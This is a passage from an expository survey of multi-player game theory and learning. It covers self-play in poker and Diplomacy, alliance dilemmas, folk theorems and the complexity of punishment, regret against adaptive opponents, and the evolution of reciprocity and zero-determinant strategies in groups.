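| Professionals who took part | 13 | 2 |
| Hands | 10,000 | 10,000 (5,000 each) |
| Pluribus's win rate, thousandths of a big blind per hand | 48 | 32 |
| Standard error | 25 | 15 |
| One-tailed p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |

Each professional had won more than a million dollars at poker. The big blind, the second of the two forced bets that open a hand, was $100 in this version, so 48 thousandths of a big blind is about $5 per hand. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high win rate against such opponents. Even after a statistical correction for luck, the estimates are imprecise. A conventional 95 per cent interval for the first format runs from about −1 to 97 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The two formats together are more convincing than either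 alone.

### Diplomacy

Self-play did much worse in Diplomacy. Seven players each command a European power, write orders for their units and reveal those orders at the same time. A player wins outright by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. Only one player can do this, but cooperation is almost essential because units can support another player's attack or defence. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

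In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player variant with the same map and rules. In the seven-player game, six copies of DORA easily beat a single program trained on human games, but a single DORA did poorly against six such programs. DORA had apparently learned a way of playing that worked well among its copies but didn't fit with human habits.

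In a two-player zero-sum game, departing from human habits is harmless if the new strategy is good. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AlphaGo researcher David Silver on how AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner openings that Go players had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which human professionals now study. But in seven-player Diplomacy, a player who expects support in unusual situations, or offers it in ways that nobody recognises, may lose.

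A year later, much of the same team built Diplodocus, which stays closer to human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a model to imitate people. They then ran self-play in which each player maximised

expected payoff − λ × (distance from the imitation model).

A large λ keeps play close to what people do, and a small λ prioritizes winning. When Diplodocus plans, it models the other players with various values of λ but chooses its own moves with a very small one. It therefore plays to win against opponents who behave roughly like people.

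Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people. A player's score was the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so equally good players would average 14 per cent. The two versions averaged 27 and 26 per cent and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd. The standard errors were about 4 percentage points, so the results don't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is clear.

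Starting self-play from human data wasn't enough to match Diplodocus. In games among programs, a version of DORA that started from the imitation model scored 15 per cent, compared with 13 for DORA itself and 28 to 29 for Diplodocus. Without the penalty for departing from human play, training gradually moved the program away from it.

*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to play no-press Diplomacy and tested it against programs including Cicero, Meta's earlier Diplomacy agent. Each test game put one agent against six copies of another, so the tests didn't measure how well an agent plays against several different opponents at once.

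*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose models, with no training for the game, on the full version of Diplomacy, which includes negotiation. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, when nobody could talk, but only 0.65 points more with negotiation, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Its lead may have shrunk because o3 kept its agreements, which limited its attacks. Between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders contained errors. Both o3 and Kimi-K2 are now old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

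### Alliances that learners fail to form

In a zero-sum game with more than two players, two of them can gain by forming an alliance at the expense of a third. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show that forming such an alliance is often a social dilemma. They fix one player's strategy and check whether the remaining two face a dilemma. Among 1,000 random symmetric three-player games with two actions, 54 per cent contained one.

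In Hughes and colleagues' rescaled version of the majority game, for example, three players each choose 0 or 1 and share a prize of 1. Each gets 1/3 if all three match. Otherwise, the two who match get 1/2 each. Suppose Ada always plays 0. Ben and Cal would do best by both playing 1, but if only Ben does so, he gets nothing. Playing 0 never does worse for Ben and sometimes does better, so learners who adjust gradually both end up playing 0 and getting 1/3 each, unless they both start at 1.

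In the minority game, the obstacle is greed rather than fear. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and a player who chooses differently from the other two takes the whole prize. If Ada always plays 0, Ben and Cal can each win only by being the only one to play 1. Both learn to play 1, so Ada takes the prize. If Ben and Cal had each played 0 three quarters of the time, they would have won an average of 3/8 of the prize between them.

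Hughes and colleagues found the same problem in a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, and on every turn a player gives one of their chips to another player or throws it away. The players with the most chips at the end share the prize. Two players who exchange chips can beat the third and get half the prize each, but a player who gives first may get nothing back. Neural networks that learned independently soon threw all their chips away, and the three tied. A network did learn to give when it had a partner programmed to return its gifts, so the difficulty was in starting an alliance.

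Contracts solved the problem. If two players offered each other the same deal, the game enforced it. Two learners with access to contracts consistently shut out a third without access, and when all three had access, they competed for partners. A weaker version, which only penalized players for breaking a deal, also worked, but at first the learners avoided making contracts because they kept breaking them by accident. Hughes and colleagues had to force them to offer contracts some of the time during training.

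This concern applies to self-play more generally. If a program's copies never form alliances in training, the program gets no practice at joining alliances or defending against them.

### Structure or honest opponents

Pluribus may have succeeded because multiplayer poker is close to a set of two-player games, one between each pair of players. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players, whether human or self-taught, stay in a part of Texas hold 'em where this is true and the two-player games are stable. This seems plausible, since most players usually fold early and leave two to contest the pot. But the full game is too large to check directly, and Leduc poker is limited evidence because it is much smaller and has half as many players.

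Pluribus may also have won because its opponents didn't work together. In the games with five professionals, collusion was difficult because the players used aliases, didn't know who else was taking part, and earned more if they personally did better. The copies of Pluribus couldn't deliberately collude either, because they didn't know who their opponents were. The organisers of the Diplomacy tournament kept players anonymous and paid them by the hour to discourage collusion. So neither experiment shows what happens when two people team up against the program.

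Honest opponents can't fully explain why self-play works, however. DORA played people under the same anti-collusion rules as Diplodocus and still did badly. In the 30-player game from the work on equal shares, self-play lost heavily even though the opponents were fixed and independent. The structural explanation better fits the difference between poker and Diplomacy. An attack in Diplomacy may succeed only if a third player supports it, so its value depends on a combination of moves that pair games can't capture. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the games differ in other ways and nobody has measured δ or γ for either.

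The structural explanation also doesn't extend to collusion. The conjecture is that Texas hold 'em is close to a stable set of pair games in the situations that good players get into when each plays for themselves. If this were true in every situation, two opponents who coordinated their bets would gain little, since each could hurt a third player only through their own pair game with that player. But two partners could leave those situations, for instance by raising each other with weak hands until the third player folds. They could also tell each other their cards, which the theory doesn't allow for. So the conjecture, if it is right, explains why Pluribus beat honest professionals, but it doesn't imply that Pluribus would beat players who collude.

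## Threats and punishment in repeated games with three or more players

Two players who work together can hurt a third, and in a repeated game the prospect of joint punishment may keep all of them cooperating. Threats in two-player games are easy to compute and can support almost any reasonable outcome, but with more players the punishers have to find a joint punishment, coordinate it and be willing to carry it out.

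### The folk theorem

Suppose Ada and Ben play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from earlier, and the game continues after each round with probability δ. Both cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever. If Ada keeps cooperating, she expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). If she defects, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9, she expects 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, find the same threshold in their version of the game. Below that threshold, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium.

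The *folk theorem* generalises this example. It covers every combination of average payoffs that the players can produce by alternating between outcomes of the one-shot game, as long as each player gets more than their minmax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold them. If the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game produces each such combination. The players follow an agreed schedule of moves, and if one departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax value forever.

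The theorem covers unfair outcomes too. Ada and Ben could alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only Ada defects. She then averages 4 and Ben averages 1.5, which he accepts because refusing would leave him with 1.

This basic version holds for any number of players. In the public goods game, if everyone stops contributing forever once somebody free-rides, contributing is an equilibrium when δ is at least (n − k)/(k(n − 1)). With k = 2, this threshold is 1/4 for three players and 1/3 for four, and it stays below 1/2 however large the group is. But this strategy requires everyone to notice even a single missing contribution, and one mistake ends cooperation for the whole group.

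The punishment in this game is obvious, and players have a reason to carry it out because keeping the money is the best reply. In other games, the punishment can be less obvious, or carrying it out may not be a best reply.

### Finding the punishment

To punish Ada in a two-player game, Ben can ignore his own payoffs and choose the mixed strategy that minimises her highest possible payoff. He can find this strategy quickly with a linear program, because the problem is a two-player zero-sum game. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the folk theorem to find equilibria in polynomial time for two-player repeated games in which players care about their average payoffs. Finding an equilibrium of the one-shot game is PPAD-hard, so repetition makes the problem easier.

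With three players, Ben and Cal have to randomise independently when they punish Ada, and a linear program can't handle the products of their probabilities. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that even approximating Ada's minmax value is *NP-hard*. A fast method for this would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

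One of those problems is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always have different colours. To connect it to punishment, Borgs and colleagues use a game in which Ben and Cal each name one of the n points and a colour for it. Ada picks one of the two players and guesses which point that player named. She wins 1 if she is right, or if Ben and Cal contradict each other by giving one point two colours or two linked points the same colour.

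If a valid colouring exists, Ben and Cal can each name a random point and its colour without ever contradicting each other, so Ada wins with probability 1/n. If no valid colouring exists, they sometimes contradict each other, and Ada can win with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). An accurate minmax value would therefore show whether a colouring exists. But the gap can be small. With ten points, the value is 0.1 if a colouring exists and at least about 0.103 if not, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method for finding approximate punishments.

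If Ben and Cal could share a secret random number, they could both name the same random point and always colour it red. They would never contradict each other on any network, and Ada would win with probability 1/n. So the game is hard to solve only because Ben and Cal have to randomise independently.

Borgs and colleagues also show that the problem stays NP-hard in symmetric three-player games. It becomes tractable, at least approximately, when there are few actions and payoffs depend only on how many others choose each action, as in the public goods game.

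### A repeated game in which threats don't help

Borgs and colleagues rule out a fast general method for finding an equilibrium of the repeated game, including methods that don't use the minmax values. Their proof adds a *kibitzer*, a bystander who gives unwanted advice, to an arbitrary one-shot game.

Let Ada and Ben be the original players and Cal the kibitzer. In each round, Ada and Ben choose their moves but don't collect the usual payoffs. At the same time, Cal names one of them and suggests an alternative move. The named player pays Cal whatever they would have gained by making that move instead, or receives from Cal whatever they would have lost. The player Cal didn't name gets nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both cooperate and Cal suggests that Ada defect, she pays Cal 5 − 3 = 2. If both defect and Cal suggests that Ada cooperate, Cal pays her 1.

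The proof that threats are useless here has three steps:

1. Everyone can avoid losing on average. Ada and Ben can each play a best reply to the other in the original game. Cal can break even by suggesting moves to Ada with the same probabilities that she uses herself.
2. The payoffs add up to zero, so in any equilibrium of the repeated game everyone averages exactly zero.
3. Suppose that in some round Ada and Ben don't play an equilibrium of the original game. Cal can name a player who would gain by switching, make a profit, and break even in all later rounds. This contradicts step 2.

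Ada and Ben must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every round. They can't deter Cal with a threat, because nothing they do can hold Cal's payoff below zero.

The same construction works with k original players, so an algorithm that solves repeated games with k + 1 players can also be used to solve one-shot games with k players. Since one-shot games are PPAD-hard for two players, repeated games are PPAD-hard for three. This holds even when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1, because the two-player problem is already hard with payoffs of 0 and 1, and the kibitzer game uses only differences between those payoffs. Accepting an approximate equilibrium doesn't make the problem easier, because a computer can simulate play of the approximate equilibrium strategies for a while and extract an approximate equilibrium of the one-shot game.

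One objection is that nobody can average more than zero in the kibitzer game, so there is no surplus for a threat to protect. Borgs and colleagues reply that players could also have an option to reduce the others' payoffs slightly without lowering their own. This makes threats possible, and the proof still works if the reduction is small compared with the permitted error. But the threats are still very weak, so the theorem doesn't show that games with strong threats are hard. It shows only that no fast method works for all three-player games, unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved quickly.

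### Learning rules that are best replies to themselves

Borgs and colleagues conclude from this that for any efficient general learning rule, including the low-regret rules from earlier, there are repeated games with three or more players in which a player whose opponents all use the rule does better with a different strategy. Otherwise, simulating copies of the rule would be a fast way to compute an equilibrium in any such game, which is impossible under the same assumption. The rule may still be a best reply to itself in many games.

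Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, had already constructed learning algorithms for two players from which neither can gain more than a little by deviating, whatever the payoffs. The players must be able to see each other's moves and payoffs. They start without knowing the game, so they first try every pair of moves in a fixed order, which takes 100 rounds if each has ten moves. They then play a Nash equilibrium of the game they have learned, and punish any player who deviates.

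"Efficient" here refers to the number of rounds. The algorithm also has to compute a one-shot equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard. With two players, an equilibrium from Littman and Stone's method could probably replace the one-shot equilibrium.

### Punishers who share a secret

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the kibitzer proof but dispute its relevance. They argue that if we care about fast computation because players have limited computing power, then a player who deviates should be limited too. They therefore consider only deviations computable in polynomial time. They also let players keep private memories between rounds, and assume that secure *public-key encryption* exists, in which anyone can use a person's public key to encrypt a message that only that person can read.

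Under these assumptions, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of sufficiently patient players. For example, suppose Ada deviates in a repeated majority game. Ben and Cal need a shared coin to hold her payoff below 0, but they have no private channel, and Ada sees every move.

1. Before the deviation, everyone follows a fixed schedule of moves based on a correlated equilibrium.
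2. After Ada deviates, Ben and Cal each create a public key and spell it out through their moves, one binary digit per round.
3. Ben picks a random number, encrypts it with Cal's public key and spells out the result in the same way. Ada sees the message but can't read it.
4. Ben and Cal feed the number into the same *pseudorandom function*, which produces coin tosses that Ada can't predict. They use these tosses to coordinate their punishment from then on.

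A linear program can find the punishment, because punishers who share a coin act as a single player.

If Ada and Ben share a secret, encryption also lets them keep Cal from profiting in the kibitzer game. Cal has to suggest a fixed alternative without knowing their moves, just like a player who opts out of a coarse correlated equilibrium. Ada and Ben can therefore stop him by playing a coarse correlated equilibrium of their original game, which is easy to find. A kibitzer with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, predict their moves and profit. Borgs and colleagues allow such a kibitzer, so the two results don't contradict each other.

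The scheme requires very patient players, because a key of 2,000 binary digits takes 2,000 rounds to announce, and Ada can do as she likes in the meantime. Players who can talk privately could agree on a random number instead. Halpern and colleagues also extend the result to large networks in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours.

### Punishers who need a reason to punish

Punishing a player forever may also hurt the punishers, so that player may doubt that they will carry out the threat. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such empty threats by requiring the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including one in which a player has just deviated.

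Fudenberg and Maskin proved that with two sufficiently patient players, credible threats can support every outcome covered by the folk theorem. After a deviation, the players hold each other to their minmax values for a fixed number of rounds, then return to their original sequence of play. If either player stops punishing early, the punishment starts again.

With three players, there may be no set of moves that punishes everyone at once. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, Ada, Ben and Cal each choose between two actions. Each gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Ben and Cal can hold Ada to 0 by choosing different actions, so the basic folk theorem allows an average payoff of 0.1. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, however patient they are.

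To see why, consider the probabilities with which the players choose the first action in some round. At least two of the three must be on the same side of 1/2 (or equal to it). The remaining player can match those two with probability at least 1/4. So whatever the plan is, somebody can get at least 1/4 in the current round by choosing their best action. Let w be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Whatever punishment follows, it must itself be such an equilibrium, so it leaves the deviator with at least w. If deviating isn't to pay, then

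w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw,

which simplifies to w ≥ 1/4. The players can reach this value by tossing fair coins in every round.

The problem is that Ben and Cal suffer as much as Ada when they punish her, and they can't get a reward afterwards that she doesn't share. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore add a condition called *full dimensionality*, which requires the payoff combinations above the minmax values to fill an n-dimensional region when there are n players. With three players, this region must be a solid, but in the example it is only a line because all three payoffs are always equal.

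When the condition holds, patient players can again support every outcome in the folk theorem. They hold an offender to the minmax value long enough to cancel the offender's gain, then switch permanently to a schedule that gives each punisher a small bonus. A punisher who shirks becomes the next offender and loses the bonus. Suppose punishing lowers a punisher's payoff by 5 per round for ten rounds and the bonus is 0.1 per round. The bonus then takes about 500 rounds to make up the loss, so it is large enough if players expect another thousand rounds but not if they expect another hundred.

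Most games meet the full dimensionality condition, including the public goods game with three players and k = 2. Fully cooperative games such as Hanabi don't, but players who share every payoff have little need for threats. Halpern and colleagues also give a version of their encrypted scheme with credible threats, in which punishment lasts for a limited time. This version doesn't need full dimensionality because it only has to support one equilibrium, not every payoff in the folk theorem.

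### Regret when opponents react

Ordinary regret is calculated with the opponents' past moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for threats. If two tit-for-tat players cooperate for ten rounds, each earns 30. Always defecting against the same ten moves would have earned 50, so each has a regret of 20, even though a real tit-for-tat partner would have retaliated.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, define *repeated policy regret*, which compares what a player earned with what another strategy would have earned, given how the opponents would have responded to it. In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, the best alternative is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. That earns 32, compared with the player's 30, so the regret is 2, and it stays at 2 however long the game lasts.

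Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can't guarantee low regret of this kind against opponents with perfect memories, who may punish the learner forever for an early move. Their main condition for low regret is that the influence of old moves fades exponentially. The permanent punishments in the basic folk theorem violate this condition, because one old defection still determines every later move.

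If all players achieve low repeated policy regret, their strategies form an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium, at least against deviations that don't change too quickly over time. Liu and colleagues note that the kibitzer result makes an efficient way to achieve this unlikely without further assumptions. They give an algorithm for a coarse correlated version of the equilibrium with any number of players. This doesn't conflict with the kibitzer result, because the players can correlate their moves.

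The guarantees for individual learners hold under narrower conditions as players are added. One algorithm, which minimises a simplified form of the regret, has a guarantee only against opponents who react very weakly. If opponents have two actions, their probability of cooperating may differ by at most 0.07 between any two histories in a two-player game, 0.05 with three players and 0.02 with ten. Even 0.07 is too little to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gains at least 1 per round and the strongest reaction allowed lowers the defector's payoff by less than 0.3.

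Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions if opponents change their strategies slowly, but it has to keep track of every possible recent history. If each player has two actions and a history covers three rounds, there are 64 possible histories for two players, 512 for three and about a billion for ten.

Learners can also reach cooperative outcomes without minimising this kind of regret. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove that Q-learning and several gradient-based rules can reach a wide range of payoffs, including collusive ones, in repeated games where players remember a limited number of rounds. The result is similar to the folk theorem.

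## Reciprocity in groups

The folk theorem allows cooperation in groups of any size, but the strategies that sustain it can be elaborate. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is much simpler and works well for two players, but it is unclear how to define it for larger groups.

### Several moves and one reply

Suppose Ada, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve play a repeated public goods game with k = 1.5 and a contribution of 10 coins. In each round, a player sees four moves but can make only one in reply. Under a strict version of tit-for-tat, players contribute only if all four others did so in the last round. Under a lenient version, three of the four are enough. Here is what happens if Eve never contributes and the others all use the same rule:

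| Coins gained per round | Eve | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone contributed | 5 | 5 |
| First round, either rule | 12 | 2 |
| Later rounds, strict rule | 0 | 0 |
| Later rounds, lenient rule | 12 | 2 |

The strict rule makes free-riding unprofitable in the long run, but the four contributors lose as much per round as Eve does. A single mistake also ends cooperation. If all five use the rule and Eve forgets to contribute once, the others withhold their contributions in the next round, and from then on everyone sees refusals and nobody contributes. Under the lenient rule, cooperation survives a single mistake, but Eve can collect 12 coins per round forever. Everyone would like to be in her position, but the rule tolerates only one free-rider. If Dee also stops contributing, the other three each see only two contributions and stop too.

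In *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) favour a third version, *proportional tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the last round. With two players, this is ordinary tit-for-tat. Against Eve, the others contribute with probability 1, then 0.75, then 0.56, and so on towards zero. If all five use the rule and one makes a mistake, the expected number of contributors stays at four, and play eventually settles at full cooperation or full defection. The group therefore recovers with probability 4/5 and collapses with probability 1/5.

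### Getting started among defectors

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied how reciprocity evolves in groups. In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common through reproduction or imitation. In their model, groups of n players from a larger population play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some players always defect. The reciprocators cooperate in the first round and continue as long as enough of the others cooperated in the previous round.

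Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, give payoffs for the public goods version. Suppose groups form at random, each contribution is 1 and the game lasts T rounds on average. A strict reciprocator loses 1 − k/n in the first round unless all n − 1 others are reciprocators too. If reciprocators make up a share x of the population, the probability of such a group is x^(n − 1). They do as well as defectors when

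x^(n − 1) = (1 − k/n)/((T − 1)(k − 1)).

Below this share they die out, and above it they take over. With k = 1.5 and T = 100, the shares are:

| Group size | Share of strict reciprocators needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 40 | 90% |

Reciprocity can spread from a few reciprocators when agents interact in pairs, but in groups of ten it spreads only if reciprocators are already a majority. Boyd and Richerson concluded that reciprocity is likely to evolve only in quite small groups.

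Rare reciprocators have better chances if they tend to meet each other, as relatives do. Suppose each of the other members of a rare reciprocator's group has a 5 per cent chance of also being a reciprocator. In a pair, the reciprocator meets another 5 per cent of the time. In a group of ten that needs eight reciprocators, the chance of having enough is about 3 in 100 million if the others' types are independent, as the 1988 model assumed. But relatives come in clusters, so if one of the others is a reciprocator, the rest are more likely to be. With the formula that Boyd and colleagues derive for this, the chance rises to 3 in 100,000. If only three of the ten have to be reciprocators, it is about 10 per cent.

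So cooperation evolves more easily than the 1988 model predicted, but Boyd and colleagues still find that it evolves only if groups are small and relatedness is at the high end of the estimates for hunter-gatherers. Tolerant rules also fail if contributing brings no net gain at the tolerated level of cooperation. With k = 2, for example, contributors lose money whenever fewer than half of the group contribute, and repeating the game adds to their losses.

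Reciprocity does somewhat better when players can vary how much they contribute. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* finds that this graded reciprocity succeeds from a much wider range of starting shares of the population than all-or-nothing reciprocity. But graded reciprocators can realistically invade a population of defectors only when the return on a contribution is close to its maximum.

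Larger groups can also make cooperation easier to sustain once it is established. Duffy and Xie (2016) found this when sufficiently patient players from a fixed population are randomly divided into new groups each round and defect forever once they have seen a defection. In larger groups, more people see each defection, so the punishment spreads faster.

### More players, more equilibria

Lenient reciprocators have two break-even points instead of one. In the five-player game above, with T = 100, they die out if they start below about 26 per cent of the population. Above that they spread, but only to about 49 per cent, because free-riders do well in groups that tolerate them. At that level, only 18 per cent of groups contain the four reciprocators needed to keep cooperation going.

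When two strategies compete in a two-player game, the average payoff of each changes linearly with its share of the population, so the two payoffs can be equal at most at one mixture, unless they are always equal. With n players, the payoffs are polynomials of degree up to n − 1, so they can be equal at up to n − 1 mixtures.

Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, give the general limit. An *internal equilibrium* is a mixture in which every strategy is present and all earn the same. With n players and a strategies, there can be at most (n − 1)^(a − 1) isolated internal equilibria:

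| Players | 2 strategies | 3 strategies | 4 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 9 | 81 | 729 |

These are upper limits, and most games are far below them. When Gokhale and Traulsen drew payoffs at random for four players and three strategies, only about 24 per cent of games had two or more internal equilibria. Duong, Tran and Han (2018), in *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria*, later derived an exact formula for the probability of each number in random games with two strategies. Many of the equilibria are also unstable, so populations don't stay at them. *Evolutionary dynamics of complex multiple games* includes a four-player game with all nine possible internal equilibria, four of them stable. Where such a population ends up depends on where it starts. A two-player game with three strategies has at most one isolated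 mixture of all three.

### How much one player can control

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. This is more control than researchers had thought a single player had. A strategy that enforces such a relation is called a *zero-determinant strategy*, after a step in their proof.

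For example, with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose Ada cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 if both cooperated in the last round
- 1/2 if only Ben defected
- 7/26 if only Ada defected
- 0 if both defected

Ada and Ben each get 1 when both defect, and Ada's average gain above 1 is now always three times Ben's. If Ben always cooperates, she averages 3.73 and he averages 1.91. If he always defects, both average 1. Ben does best by cooperating in every round, even though Ada gets most of the benefit. Strategies like Ada's are called *extortionate*.

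To see why this works, count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Ada chooses her probabilities so that

probability of cooperating next − current move = φ × (s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l − other's payoff).

Over many rounds, the left side averages zero, because the changes in Ada's rate of cooperation have to cancel out. The bracket on the right therefore averages zero too, which gives

other's average payoff = s × own average payoff + (1 − s) × l.

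In the example, s is 1/3 and l is 1. The number φ only affects how quickly the averages approach this relation. Tit-for-tat has s = 1, which makes the two payoffs equal.

Hilbe and colleagues show that this argument works in every symmetric social dilemma, with any number of players, if "other's payoff" becomes the average payoff of all the others. Proportional tit-for-tat again has s = 1 in the public goods game, so a player who uses it earns as much as the others do on average. The threshold versions of tit-for-tat don't guarantee this.

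But Ada's probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which limits the relations she can enforce. She can enforce fewer in larger groups, because her contribution makes less difference to each of the others. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* finds that her power also shrinks as the multiplication factor grows. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) extends the analysis to games that may end after any round, and derives how likely another round must be for a player to have a given kind of control.

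Players can recover some of this control by forming an alliance, which here means agreeing to use the same zero-determinant strategy. They don't have to communicate during play. Hilbe and colleagues' formulas give these results for the public goods game with k = 2:

| Group size | Highest ratio of own payoff to others' average that one extortioner can enforce | Allies needed to fix the outsiders' average payoff at some level | Allies needed for unlimited extortion |
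|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 34 | 50 |

In large groups, about a third of the players have to form an alliance to control what the rest earn. In the volunteer's dilemma, even large alliances can extort only to a limited degree. Hilbe and colleagues leave open how alliances would form, and the experiments on alliances described earlier suggest that learners may have difficulty forming them.

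Controlling an average is also less useful than controlling one opponent. Suppose that in a three-player game with k = 2, Ada ensures that she earns twice the average of Ben and Cal. If Ben and Cal always contribute, they earn 0.6 each. If Cal stops contributing, he earns 0.8 and Ben earns −0.2. Ben and Cal earn the most as a pair when both contribute, but each earns more when only the other does. Extortion gives a single opponent a reason to cooperate, but it can leave two opponents in a social dilemma with each other.

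Generosity may work better than extortion in groups. In simulated seven-player games against random strategies, Hilbe and colleagues found that extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over outsiders, but sufficiently large generous alliances earned the most. Generous allies accept a larger share of any loss, so they avoid long cycles of retaliation.

### Longer memories

The strategies so far react only to the last round. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, studied players who remember more rounds. They considered strategies that keep a whole population cooperating, and calculated what fraction of them can resist every non-cooperative mutant. They did the same for strategies that keep a population defecting.

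As groups grow, a smaller fraction of cooperative strategies and a larger fraction of defecting ones are resistant. Longer memories have the opposite effect, because they help players punish occasional defections. Some cooperative strategies are always resistant if groups are small compared with the whole population, even when the groups are large.

Stewart and Plotkin also let memory evolve in simulated populations of ten. Memories grew longer and cooperators replaced defectors when the players met in pairs, but when all ten played in one group, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defectors stayed dominant. The multiplication factor was 1.2 in both cases, so a player who contributed 1 lost a net 0.4 in a pair and 0.88 in the group of ten. The simulations therefore don't isolate the effect of having more co-players to track.

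Stewart and Plotkin's players remember how often the others cooperated in total. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, constructed a strategy for players who also remember who defected. It cooperates fully with copies of itself but never lets any co-player earn more than it does in the long run, at least when mistakes are very rare. Such strategies are called *friendly rivals*.

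If everyone uses a friendly-rival strategy, nobody can gain by switching to another strategy. A player who switches can't earn more than any of the others, and the group's total can't exceed what full cooperation produces, so the switcher gets at most an equal share of that total.

Murase and Baek's strategy has five rules:

1. Cooperate if everyone did in the last round.
2. After cooperation breaks down, cooperate if nobody has defected more often than you since then.
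3. Defect if somebody has.
4. If nobody remembers a round of full cooperation, cooperate when all players but one did so in the last round.
5. Otherwise, defect.

Rules 1 to 3 apply only while the players' defection counts in memory differ by less than n. If Ada defects by mistake in a three-player game, Ben and Cal defect in the next round while she cooperates. All three have then defected once, so they return to cooperation.

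With n players, the strategy needs to remember the last 2n − 1 rounds, which is three for two players, five for three and 19 for ten. Any friendly rival needs to remember at least n rounds. Three players need more information than two partly because a player who sees someone defect may not be able to tell whether the defector is punishing a mistake or attacking. Players don't have to store every detail of these rounds, because the rules mostly use the last round and the differences in how often each player has defected.

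The strategy is good at preserving cooperation. With a mistake in one of every 10,000 moves, copies of it cooperated 99.9 per cent of the time in pairs, 99.7 per cent in groups of three and 97.8 per cent in groups of four. But it is practically unable to start cooperation among defectors, because recovering from full defection requires all but one of the players to cooperate by mistake in the same round. At that error rate, this would take an average of about 33 million rounds with three players and 250 billion with four.

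A friendly rival's evolutionary advantages are also less certain with more than two players. In the two-player game, no mutant invading a population of friendly rivals does better than chance, but Murase and Baek can't rule out a successful mutant with three or more players. They tested five million random mutants against the three-player version, and none did better than chance. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) later simulated whether friendly rivals emerge in evolving populations that play the two-player game, and found that dividing a population into groups favours these long-memory strategies.

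The *all-or-none* rule is much simpler and can also recover from mistakes. Players cooperate if everybody or nobody cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defect. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* studies this family of strategies. After one mistake, everyone defects for one round and then cooperates again, whatever the size of the group. Patient players have no reason to deviate if k is at least 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.33 for two players, 1.67 for five and never more than 2. But a player who always defects can exploit the others every second round. Murase and Baek's strategy prevents this.

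### Replies aimed at one player

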